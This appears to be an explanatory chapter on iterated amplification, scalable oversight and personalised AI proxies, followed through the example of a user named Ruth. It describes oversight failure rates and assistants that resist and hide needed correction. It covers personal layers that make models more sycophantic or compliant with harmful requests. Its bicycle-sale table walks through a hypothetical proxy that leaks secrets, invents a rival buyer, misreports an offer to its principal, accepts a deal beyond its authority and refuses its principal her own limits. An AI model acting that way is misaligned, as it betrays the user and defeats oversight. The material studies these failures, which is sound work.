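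Distillation would fail to preserve alignment if the new model matched the team's answers during training while pursuing some other goal. Researchers call this a failure of *inner alignment*. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses inner alignment separately from *outer alignment*, which here means whether the team's judgement was a good target for training.

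Amplification can fail even if every copy is honest. In one of Christiano's examples, a team asks one copy what the user wants and gets a description of her values, then asks another copy which behaviour would be best according to those values. Although both questions sound harmless, the team is now optimising for a description that may be wrong, and the procedure gives the user no way to correct it.

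Developers also have to choose how the new model learns from the team. It can imitate the team's answers, or it can learn to produce answers the team rates highly. Christiano prefers the second method, training on approval, which lets the model find good answers the team would not have thought of. But it also rewards answers the team overrates.

If distillation were perfect and the loop never stopped, the result would be a person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Christiano named this limiting case HCH in 2016, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". If everyone consults two copies, a tree with 20 levels contains 2²⁰ − 1 people, or just over a million. With Ruth at the top, HCH's answer is roughly what she would conclude if a million copies of her worked on the question. Christiano called HCH his best way so far to specify a person's "enlightened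 judgment", which makes it one candidate for her preferences on reflection. He added that it has plenty of problems. One is that the copies would share all of Ruth's blind spots.

### Whose judgement the loop amplifies

Cotra's H is a human assistant who works for a client, so the overseer and the user are different people. Cotra first says that the system should stay aligned with the user's interests, but she later describes the amplification step as preserving alignment with H's values. If H is conscientious, the two may be nearly the same. The difference matters more for a proxy that is supposed to represent Ruth, because information about Ruth's wishes enters the loop only through H.

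In his 2019 exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai had come to understand the proposal as choosing actions that a hypothetical person would judge good after hearing an explanation. He asked whether that person was the end user, judging by what she wants, or an overseer, judging by what he thinks the user wants. Christiano had remarked in the same discussion that "corrigible" means corrigible by somebody, and that people usually don't say who.

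If Ruth is the overseer, the loop amplifies her own judgement, including everything she knows about her life and has never told anyone. But she would have to spend time demonstrating how to split up questions. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on simple puzzles, the system needed between 6,000 and 24,000 of these demonstrations, which would take Ruth 100 to 400 hours at a minute each. A modern language model can already split up many questions and would probably need far fewer, but few users would put in even ten hours.

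Ruth also becomes a less reliable overseer as the work gets harder. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a user deciding whether to accept a model's answer to the judge in a *consultancy*, an experiment in which one adviser argues for an answer and a less capable judge questions it. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when two advisers argued for opposite answers. The adviser caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. If an assistant persuaded Ruth to accept a wrong answer in this way, later rounds would amplify the mistake.

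A trained worker could oversee the system instead, by judging what Ruth would want. The loop then amplifies the worker's idea of what she wants. The developer has to pay the worker, but can spread some of the cost over many users. The worker can spend an hour on a question that Ruth would give ten seconds. Amplification also helps the worker guess better, because copies of the assistant can search Ruth's old messages for evidence if she allows it.

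But searching can't reveal what Ruth never wrote down. Where the evidence runs out, the worker has to fall back on what most people want, or on what he would want himself. A model that imitates him will do the same, and a hundred copies of it may then agree, which could easily be mistaken for confirmation. Ruth also has to let the worker, a stranger, see her affairs, and his employer may have an interest in what she buys.

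Using a model of the user as the overseer would take the least of the user's time. Christiano and colleagues do something similar to save H's time. They train a second model, H′, to predict how H would split up questions and combine the answers, then use H′ to generate the training data. The assistants' answers change as they improve, so the researchers have to keep updating H′ with new decisions from H to predict how H would react to the new answers. If developers built a model once from Ruth's messages and never updated it, it would lack this information.

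When the overseer is a model, the loop amplifies a prediction of Ruth's judgement. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were hardly better than a guess from demographic facts. If the prediction of Ruth's judgement is no better than that, every round will train the proxy on a typical person's wishes, and the loop will include no one who knows Ruth well enough to object.

The most practical arrangement is probably for a worker or a model to oversee whatever any competent person can judge, and for Ruth to answer the few questions that depend on her. The system would then have to identify those questions.

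### A job in another city

Suppose a firm in another city offers Ruth a job, and she asks her proxy, "Should I take this job?" It might split the question like this:

| Subquestion | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How much more would she take home after tax? | Any competent assistant |
| What is the rent on a flat like hers? | Any competent assistant |
| How long is the commute, and what does it cost? | Any competent assistant |
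| How likely is the firm to cut the job within two years? | Any competent assistant, roughly |
| Could she move away from her father, whom she visits every week? | Only Ruth |
| How much risk of losing her job would she accept? | Only Ruth |
| Do the gains outweigh the losses? | Only Ruth, once she has the other answers |

The questions about money and travel split further, into income tax, pension contributions, train fares and so on. Copies of an assistant can work on all of these at once and check one another's figures. Ruth might need a weekend to do the same research, but she could check a sample of it in a few minutes.

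Suppose the copies find that taking the job would leave Ruth $4,000 a year better off after tax, rent, commuting and a monthly trip home, but that she would see her father 12 times a year instead of 50. If each of the 38 lost visits is worth $50 to her, she loses $1,900 and should take the job. If each is worth $200, she loses $7,600 and should stay. The answer changes at about $105 a visit. Ruth probably doesn't think about her father in dollars, but the calculation shows that the decision depends on how much she values the visits. More copies could estimate the rent more precisely, but that wouldn't settle the question. A short conversation with Ruth might.

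The two kinds of question also overlap. The rent depends on which neighbourhoods Ruth would live in, and somebody has to decide whether a flat without a garden counts as "like hers". Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about comparing two designs for a public transport system. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks to accept, and they hope the model will learn these from H along with everything else. If H is a hired worker, the model will learn the worker's judgements, and Ruth is unlikely to look for them in a rent estimate.

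In the amplification experiments, H could ask certain *primitive questions*, such as whether two points in a network were connected, and the program answered correctly at once instead of passing the question to an assistant. Ruth could take the program's role for her own proxy. When the reasoning reached a question about her father, the system would ask her instead of letting a copy of the assistant guess. She won't answer hundreds of these questions, so the system should save them for cases like the visits, where her reply could change the decision.

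### How errors build up over rounds

Suppose each round of training keeps the user's intent with probability 0.99, independently of the other rounds. The probability that it survives 20 rounds is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one assistant in five would lose the user's intent at some point. The result depends heavily on how reliable each round is. At a reliability of 0.95 per round, the intent survives with probability 0.36, and at 0.999 it survives with probability 0.98. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real reliability. Treating the rounds as separate is also a simplification, because Christiano expects the loop to run continuously alongside ordinary training.

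In practice the rounds would not be independent, because every round uses the same overseer and training method. If the only danger is a flaw in H's instructions, with a 1% chance of being there from the start, all 20 rounds succeed or fail together, and the probability of success stays at 0.99. But errors can also compound, because a slightly distorted assistant gives H slightly distorted answers, which then shape the next assistant. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and grows by a tenth each round, the probability that the intent survives 20 rounds is about 0.56.

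Correction by the user can change the figure even more. Suppose that once an assistant has lost Ruth's intent, she has a fixed chance in each later round of noticing and getting it repaired:

| Chance of repair in each round | Intent intact after 20 rounds | Intent intact after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Without repair, the probability keeps falling towards zero. If the chance of repair is *r*, the probability levels off at *r* / (*r* + 0.01), so a user who catches a problem only one time in ten keeps it above 0.9.

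Christiano's case for the method relies on a similar correcting force. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes the hope that a partly corrigible assistant becomes more corrigible as developers scale it up, so training would not have to get corrigibility exactly right. Christiano adds in his comments that an unaided person wouldn't understand at all what an advanced assistant was doing, so the overseer correcting it has to be a team of people and AI.

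The figures in the table apply only if Ruth could, in principle, notice any failure. If half the failures are invisible to her, those will accumulate as before. Even if she repaired every visible failure immediately, the probability would fall to 0.90 after 20 rounds and 0.61 after 100. A loss of corrigibility could be the worst invisible failure, because an assistant that resists correction may also hide that it needs correcting.

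*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled a related process, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The study fitted curves to results from four games between an overseer and the system it was overseeing, scored on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead normally means winning about ten games in eleven. When the overseen system was 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in code and 9.4% in a war game. Success rates were lower still against stronger systems. The overseer's opponent in these games is trying to win, whereas amplification is meant to keep the assistant on the overseer's side throughout, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for Ruth's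 proxy.

### What researchers have tested

Christiano and colleagues published the first experiments in 2018, on five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In one, the model got a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after many shuffles. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, H asks where it is after 10, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 10. A short program played the part of H. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained that using a real person would have introduced complications, so the researchers left that for later.

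The system learned to solve all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of answers, while amplification needed only thousands of demonstrations. The distilled model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the loop can be stable and efficient, but stressed that the puzzles don't show whether people can split up messy real problems.

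In 2021, a team at OpenAI led by Jeff Wu trained models on a more realistic task, summarising whole books. The models summarised short sections and then summarised those summaries, and they learned from human feedback. They were trained to write generally good summaries rather than ones suited to a particular reader.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether splitting up a question helps people judge it, but neither trained a new model on the results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was unsure of its answer. The model split questions into about nine parts on average, people answered the parts where it was least confident, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard academic questions and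 10 points on factual searches, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. All of these figures are rough because there were so few questions of each type.

Delegation made no difference on questions about whether an AI system was being deceptive. Given a conversation in which an AI gave gardening advice, the model produced subquestions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Ruth's proxy could make the same mistake by splitting her question about the job into nine questions about money and never asking about her father.

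Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by having the model explain why each part was relevant. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, which ranged from cultural knowledge and reasoning puzzles to whether an AI system was being deceptive or a household robot should refuse a task. The table compares the majority answers of small groups with and without delegation to Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

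| | Without help | With subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People became slightly more accurate overall but much worse at catching the model's errors, and catching errors is the main reason to have a human overseer. On questions that the model got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. They seem to have followed the model more closely whether it was right or wrong. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the two conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. In a smaller study, Xu and colleagues found no such pattern with delegation, but they found signs of it when people saw the model's two most likely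 answers. A simple precaution would be to ask Ruth for her own view before showing her the assistant's.

Neither study fully tests amplification. The model decided how to split the questions and people filled the gaps, whereas in Christiano's scheme H splits them, at least at first. The models were also weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A stronger assistant would make fewer mistakes, but an overseer might find the remaining ones harder to spot.

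One of Shi and colleagues' eight datasets used individual people's preferences as the target. It came from *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, in which participants talked with AI systems and recorded which replies they preferred. Shi and colleagues showed pairs of these replies to strangers and counted a choice as correct if it matched the participant's. On the 412 test questions, groups of three strangers matched the participant 46.1% of the time without help and 44.7% with delegation, a difference too small to mean much. The task was hard for anyone but the participant because some replies were nearly identical and the strangers could not see the earlier conversation.

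Two models working alone matched the participant 48.8% and 53.4% of the time, at least as often as the strangers did. This is mild evidence for using a model instead of a hired worker to guess what a user wants. But the model that writes the best replies may not be the best at judging which reply someone will like. *AttuneBench* ranked 11 models on both skills and found that the two rankings were largely independent.

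Like Cotra's H, the strangers in this test judged on someone else's behalf. None of these experiments trained an assistant on the judgements of the person it was meant to serve, so amplification with Ruth as her own overseer remains untested.

An example from the same dataset shows what a stranger can miss. A participant asked about studies of music's bad effects on hormones and preferred the reply that ended with a question about whether the findings resembled a film the participant had watched. Three people working without help chose the same reply. For the group with delegation, the model had filled in the parts of the comparison in advance: the participant's message did not mention a film, so the reply's reference to one was irrelevant or invented, and the other reply was better. All three people in this group chose the other reply. The participant had presumably mentioned the film earlier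 in the conversation, where neither the model nor the strangers could see it.

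## Running amplification for millions of users

Ruth can't do all of her proxy's training herself. At one minute each, 10,000 judgements would take her 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, which is more than most users would give. Hired overseers would need 167 million hours to do the same for a million users. Training a separate proxy from scratch for each person is therefore impractical, even without the cost of computing.

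The alternative is to train one shared model with amplified oversight and add a personal layer for each user. Paid overseers, helped by copies of the model, train both general skills, such as calculating tax and summarising contracts, and the aim of finding out what the current user wants and acting on it. If this takes 100,000 hours and the model has a million users, that is six minutes of labour per user. The personal layer then adds information about what each user wants, which the overseers can't know.

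### What the personal layer contains

The simplest personal layer is text. Ruth writes standing instructions, such as "don't give out my address until we've agreed a price", and the system keeps a memory of her conversations. That memory soon grows too long to read in full for every request, so software must select the relevant parts. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes one such memory system, A-MEM, which turns each exchange into a note with keywords, tags and a short description, and links it to related notes. When a new request arrives, A-MEM finds the five notes closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt.

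A memory can also hold guesses about the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user rents compact cars, and the guess is that they like cheap, simple options in general. A checking step rejects guesses that are too specific or that conflict with the record, and the system rewrites the rest as it learns more. Ruth can read such notes and delete the wrong ones, which is much harder with the other kinds of personal layer.

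A second option is a preference model, such as a set of Bradley–Terry scores fitted to Ruth's choices. For example, the shared model drafts several replies to Owen, the preference model scores them, and the proxy sends the one with the highest score.

The third option changes the shared model's behaviour directly, through a small set of added weights. A language model repeatedly multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a table W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

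output = W*x* + BA*x*

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, for a total of 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. For a model with 200 such tables, Ruth's layer would take up about 26 megabytes. A million users' layers would take up about 26 terabytes, which a large company can easily store.

Training the layers is harder. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) notes that the standard approach needs a separate training run for every user. A hypernetwork, a second network that produces the added weights directly from information about the user, avoids this. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes learning a shared set of small components from many users and combining them differently for each request, so Ruth's and Owen's layers could share some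 components.

Developers can also update a model's weights using ordinary conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that re-evaluates each of the model's replies using the user's next message. If the user complained about the length, for example, the model would assign the padding a lower probability, and it was trained to do so before any complaint. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Real users' complaints are probably less consistent than the simulated user's.

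### Learning a user from a few dozen choices

A preference model needs very little data from each user if people care about many of the same things. In a *factored* model, user *i*'s score for an option *x* is:

uᵢ(*x*) = Σₖ wᵢₖ fₖ(*x*)

Each feature fₖ measures something about the option, and the weight wᵢₖ is how much this user cares about it. Developers learn the features from all users' choices and then hold them constant, so they only need to learn the weights for a new user.

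For a bicycle sale, ten features might include the price, the days until collection and whether a stranger has to come to the house. Suppose Ruth's weights are 0.05 for each dollar and −0.5 for each day of waiting. If one offer pays $20 more than another but the buyer would collect two days later, it gains one point and loses one, so she is equally likely to choose either.

Tens of comparisons can be enough. Suppose the proxy only needs to place each of the ten weights in one of eight bands. That gives 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion. On average, a choice between two options can rule out at most half of the remaining combinations, so the proxy needs about 30 well-chosen comparisons, which would take Ruth half an hour instead of a month. She would need more comparisons if she sometimes chose carelessly, and fewer if the proxy started with information about which combinations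 are common.

This saving depends on the features covering what the user cares about. Suppose the bicycle belonged to Ruth's late mother, and Ruth wants it to go to somebody who will ride it. If no feature measures this, a dealer and a commuter who make the same offer get the same score, however many comparisons Ruth makes. The missing feature can also distort the other weights. If commuters tend to offer less than dealers and Ruth keeps choosing commuters, the model will give price too little weight. Her proxy might then accept a low offer from a dealer. A sentence in the proxy's text memory saying that Ruth wants the buyer to ride the bicycle could prevent this.

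*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested a factored model on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of chatbot replies, and the system used these choices to fit that person's weights. The volunteers then judged 15 more pairs, each containing a default reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version tailored to them. They preferred the tailored reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In another test, 15 questions picked to reduce uncertainty about the user worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

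*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same structure to predict choices by people whose data was not used to learn the features. PRISM, the first dataset in the table, contains chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries.

| Whose choices | Answers from each new user | Accuracy without personalisation | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 643 PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
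| 20 people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The gain ranges from about 2 to 10 points, and the users who gave the most answers gained the least. Four choices can distinguish at most 16 types of user, so the improvement on PRISM probably comes from broad differences in taste. A proxy based only on Ruth's type would miss much of what distinguishes her from other people of that type.

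*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text. After ten choices from a user, the factored model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. With the same ten choices in their prompts, two general-purpose models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance. Newer models do better on real preferences but still make many mistakes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area.

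A proxy also has to measure how reliable its estimates are to decide when to ask the user a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) observes that earlier factored models store each user's weights as fixed numbers, with no measure of uncertainty. *VISTA* (2026) keeps a range of possibilities for each user and asks the question that should help most in predicting later choices. It stops when the best remaining question would add only a small fraction of what the first one could, so some users get fewer questions than others.

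### What assistants remember and fail to forget

Text memory can hold wishes that no feature covers, but the model still has to work out what they imply. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 people who logged their meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers expanded each log to about 440 events. Roughly half were synthetic and showed the person's preferences only through behaviour. Models then had to predict the person's answers.

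With the whole log, the best of 54 models got 55.0% right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. At that rate, a proxy that had watched Ruth for a month would get nearly half of such questions wrong. Adding a profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%. The logs helped much more than people's descriptions of themselves. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the low scores aren't just due to old technology.

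Memories also go out of date. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between assistants and ten users over periods of up to three months in *From Recall to Forgetting*. In the longest version, each user had nearly 2,000 conversations, and 37% of the changes to the assistant's memory were updates or deletions. Their scoring method rewards answers for using valid facts and penalises them for using outdated ones. Suppose an answer should use four valid facts and avoid one outdated fact. It scores 0.75 if it uses three of the four, but only 0.55 if it also uses the outdated fact.

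All four language models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, often reused outdated information. Six specialised memory systems did only slightly better, though all six ran on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. For a proxy, an outdated memory could be worse than none. If Ruth's lowest price has fallen from $220 to $150, a proxy that remembers only the first figure will confidently turn down a $180 offer she wants. The proxy would avoid many of these errors if it dated each limit it recorded and checked with Ruth before making any costly decision based on an old one.

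### Buying more help at the time of use

Amplification can continue after training. When Ruth receives her forty-page employment contract, her proxy could assign a copy of the model to each clause, have other copies look into the employer's record and use a few more to check the results. This is the amplification step without the distillation that follows it in training, and running each extra copy costs money.

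In the simplest version, the proxy drafts *n* plans and picks the one that Ruth's preference model scores highest. Suppose the plans' true value to her follows a bell curve, and the scores have a correlation of ρ with that value. The table shows how much better the chosen plan is than a random one, on average, in standard deviations:

| Plans drafted | Poor preference model (ρ = 0.2) | Good preference model (ρ = 0.6) | Perfect preference model (ρ = 1) |
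|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

Choosing among ten plans with a good preference model works better than choosing among a thousand with a poor one. Experiments support this. When Barreto and colleagues used their factored model to choose among up to 40 replies, its advantage over an unpersonalised model grew with the number of replies. But *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that most of the possible gain can disappear when the system has to learn the preferences. On one task, a shared preference model trained on everyone's data chose no better than chance. On another, models trained on individual users did worse than the shared model.

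Once a proxy has a good preference model, the quality of its work depends on how much computing its user can buy. If each plan costs 50 cents, Ruth can spend $5 on ten plans, while her employer can spend $500 on a thousand. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the same problem in science, where two equally able researchers with different budgets will produce different amounts of work. Falling prices help everyone over time, but a larger budget still buys more at any given time. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that running costs rise with task complexity, so the gap may be widest for the decisions that matter most.

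Users can also pay for speed. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction in which users bid for faster service when computing is scarce, with an automatic bidder that keeps to each user's budget. In experiments, the auction gave users more total benefit than an existing system did. But bids reflect wealth as well as urgency, so a rich user's holiday plans might be processed before Ruth's contract, which is due back tonight.

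*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, a basic service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability, and suggests that neither would be easy. The table somewhat supports a basic service, because the gains from extra plans diminish quickly. With a good preference model, going from one plan to ten adds 0.92 standard deviations, and the next 990 plans add only 1.02. A modest free allowance could therefore provide much of the benefit, though it would help Ruth less when she is bargaining against someone who can buy a thousand plans.

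### Whose corrections should change the shared model

Suppose Ruth tells her proxy that it left local tax out of a rent estimate, and that she hates phone calls before ten. The tax correction would help every user, but her phone preference should affect only her, since other users may prefer early calls.

Keeping all corrections private would waste useful information. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations, pooled across users, that contained feedback. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness. When they used randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller, and the model got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding questions.

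Pooling all users' feedback would be risky. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that this feedback is a noisy training signal and gives a real example of a user praising a model for harmful replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few hundred ratings from one ordinary user can change what a model trained on feedback tells everyone else.

One remedy is to sort the feedback first. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) uses the model itself to split each message into parts and sort them into three classes. A "fix" is something every good answer to the original request needs, such as a correct fact. A "spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy from cooking, and a "null" is anything that shouldn't change the model, such as an unrelated request for a poem. Fixes train one set of added weights, which changes the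 model's normal answers. Specs train another set, which determines whether a particular answer needs refining.

This separates the tax correction from the phone calls, but all users still share the weights for refinements, so these weights reflect when a refinement suits a task, not which person wants it. A proxy service would also need to send Ruth's refinements to her own layer. For fixes, a sensible rule would be to change the shared model only after an overseer has checked the correction without relying on Ruth's word, and to limit how much any one account can contribute.

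### Unusual users

A shared model can also pull its users towards the average. When there is little data about a person, the best estimate statistically is usually a blend:

estimate = ω × (her own average) + (1 − ω) × (everyone's average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much people differ from one another, and V is the uncertainty in the person's own average. Suppose people would pay $10 on average to avoid a day's wait, with a standard deviation of $10, but Ruth would pay $30. Each of her answers is off by about $20 in either direction. After four answers, ω is 0.5 and the proxy's estimate will be about $20. It will be about $26 after 16 answers and $28 after 36. For a user whose true figure is $12, the estimate is about $11 after only four answers. The method has the lowest average error across all users, but most of that error is in the estimates for unusual users.

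*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied this formula to how 1,394 people used a 0-to-100 rating scale. Treating everyone alike gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7, and blending reduced it to 23.3. Blending towards people of the same age, region or politics would have added very little, because demographics explained almost none of the differences between people.

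The effect can be much worse when developers train a preference model on data dominated by one group. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, compared several methods on a dataset with common and rare preference styles:

| Method | Accuracy for rare preferences | Accuracy for common preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL (personalised) | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO (personalised) | 33.7% | 78.2% |
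| P-RLHF (personalised) | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on rare preferences | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

For people with rare preferences, two of the personalised methods usually picked the option the person liked less. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time, so these users would have been better off with no preference model.

PAFO first trains a specialist model for each group. It then trains a single model to reproduce the right specialist's judgement for each example, so users don't have to state their group. This nearly closes the gap, but developers have to know the groups during training, and someone who fits none of them may gain nothing. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) avoids fixed groups by emphasizing the users who are hardest to learn.

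Developers can also collect better data by spreading their questions across more people. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on a preference model's error. The bound approaches zero as more people contribute, but not as the same people answer more questions. For a fixed number of answers, it is lowest when each person gives only one. A service could then test its model separately on users with unusual preferences.

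### Whether a personal layer can weaken safeguards

The shared model's overseers train it to refuse dangerous requests and to tell users when they are wrong. A personal layer can undermine both. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with a memory of the user were more likely to go along with harmful requests, and that adding an explicit profile made this worse. The increases were largest for self-harm and medical advice. The paper's explanation is that personal details make a harmful request look like a genuine individual need. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) studied models told to play a character, rather than models that knew about their users. At first, the role-playing models complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones.

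Flattery is a more common danger. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gave 14 models a profile that matched the user, and all 14 became more likely to agree when they shouldn't. Relevant conversation without a profile had a similar effect, increasing wrongful agreement by about 2 percentage points. If Ruth's profile describes her as an experienced investor, her proxy may be less likely to tell her that her pension plan is a mistake. She also becomes worse at overseeing the proxy if it agrees with her errors.

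*From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests leaving the profile out, or summarising it differently, when a task calls for factual correction. A proxy could check Ruth's pension figures with a copy of the shared model that is given her finances but not her opinions, then use the personal layer to decide how to explain the answer. The shared model could also rule out dangerous actions before the preference model ranks the rest. Added weights need more caution because they change the model that refuses dangerous requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a continually adapting model towards unsafe behaviour, so a service would have to repeat its safety tests as each user's weights change.

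Hiding the user's details from a safety check also hides some reasons to be careful. A proxy that orders Ruth's groceries should know about her nut allergy. One possible rule is that personal information can make the proxy more cautious but never less. That would protect Ruth, but it would frustrate a nurse who has a good reason to ask about lethal doses, unless the service could confirm her job.

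## Negotiating for the user: loyalty, secrecy and authority

A proxy that knows Ruth well can still serve her badly once Owen starts writing to it. Developers train general-purpose assistants to help whoever is typing. That person is usually the user, but during the bicycle sale it is Owen, and Ruth is at work and can't object to what the proxy tells him. If he asks for the lowest price Ruth would take, the most helpful answer for him is $220, which would probably cost Ruth most of her share of the $60.

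Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, blame *sycophancy*, a habit of deferring to the current speaker that assistants learn when developers train them on human ratings. Sycophancy mostly produces flattery and wrong answers when the speaker is the user, but when the speaker is a counterparty, the assistant gives up the user's position. The usual training goals don't prevent this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loyal Agents* that a reply can be honest and useful to the other side while weakening the user's bargaining position.

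A small model with ordinary assistant training can bargain very badly for its user. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a version of Qwen3-4B bargain for a buyer. In one task, 62% of its opening messages revealed the buyer's budget or highest price. In another, the buyer hoped to get an item listed at $275 for $209. The model opened at $209, so it could not raise its offer without exceeding that target, and it ended up paying $275.

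### Five duties and how to check them

When one person hires another to bargain for them, agency law sets out what the agent owes the principal. Liu took five of these duties from the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, and turned each into a check that a program can run on a negotiation's log.

| Duty | What it requires | What the program looks for |
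|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit | A deal worse than the principal's current reservation value |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority granted | A deal or a shared document that needed approval and didn't have it |
| Confidentiality | Keep the principal's secrets | A private fact, a sign of weakness or the reservation value in anything sent to the counterparty |
| Candour | Make no false claims | A request that the principal approve an amount nobody has offered |
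| Diligence | Make a proper effort | Failure to escalate when a company stonewalls |

The checks cover only part of each duty. A sale at $220 passes the loyalty check even though it leaves Ruth no better off than if she had kept the bicycle, so Liu reports the principal's gains separately. The confidentiality check searches for specific values, such as an account number, so it can miss a paraphrase.

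Suppose a bad proxy is selling Ruth's bicycle, in a sale loosely adapted from Li and Shi's used-car example. The asking price is $300. Ruth lets the proxy accept $250 or more on its own, wants it to ask her about offers between $220 and $250, and forbids it to accept less than $220. It may not mention her divorce or her moving date, and the helmet is not for sale.

| Turn | What happens | Breach |
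|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owen asks for the lowest price Ruth would take, and the proxy tells him $220. | Confidentiality |
| 2 | Owen offers $220 and asks why she is selling. The proxy explains that she is getting divorced and has to be out by the end of the month. | Confidentiality, twice: a private fact and a deadline |
| 3 | Owen mentions two other bicycles he plans to see. The proxy invents a rival buyer at $260. | Candour, towards Owen |
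| 4 | Owen drops to $210, today only, and wants the helmet. The proxy tells Ruth that he has offered $230 and asks her to approve it. | Candour, towards Ruth |
| 5 | Ruth is in a meeting and doesn't answer. The proxy accepts $210 and includes the helmet. | Loyalty and obedience |
| 6 | Ruth asks the proxy to remind her what limits she set. It replies that it can't discuss confidential pricing. | It refuses its own principal |

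The proxy also failed in diligence, because it never mentioned Ruth's receipt for new tyres. If it had accepted $225 in turn 5 without the helmet, it would have kept to her reservation value but exceeded its authority, because she wanted it to ask her first.

Most of the damage comes from turn 1. A better proxy would have countered at $285 and left the question unanswered. Li and Shi warn that even "I can neither confirm nor deny" reveals that there is something to hide. But secrecy doesn't entitle the proxy to conceal the worn brakes from Owen.

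### Fiduciaries, and who is bound by the deal

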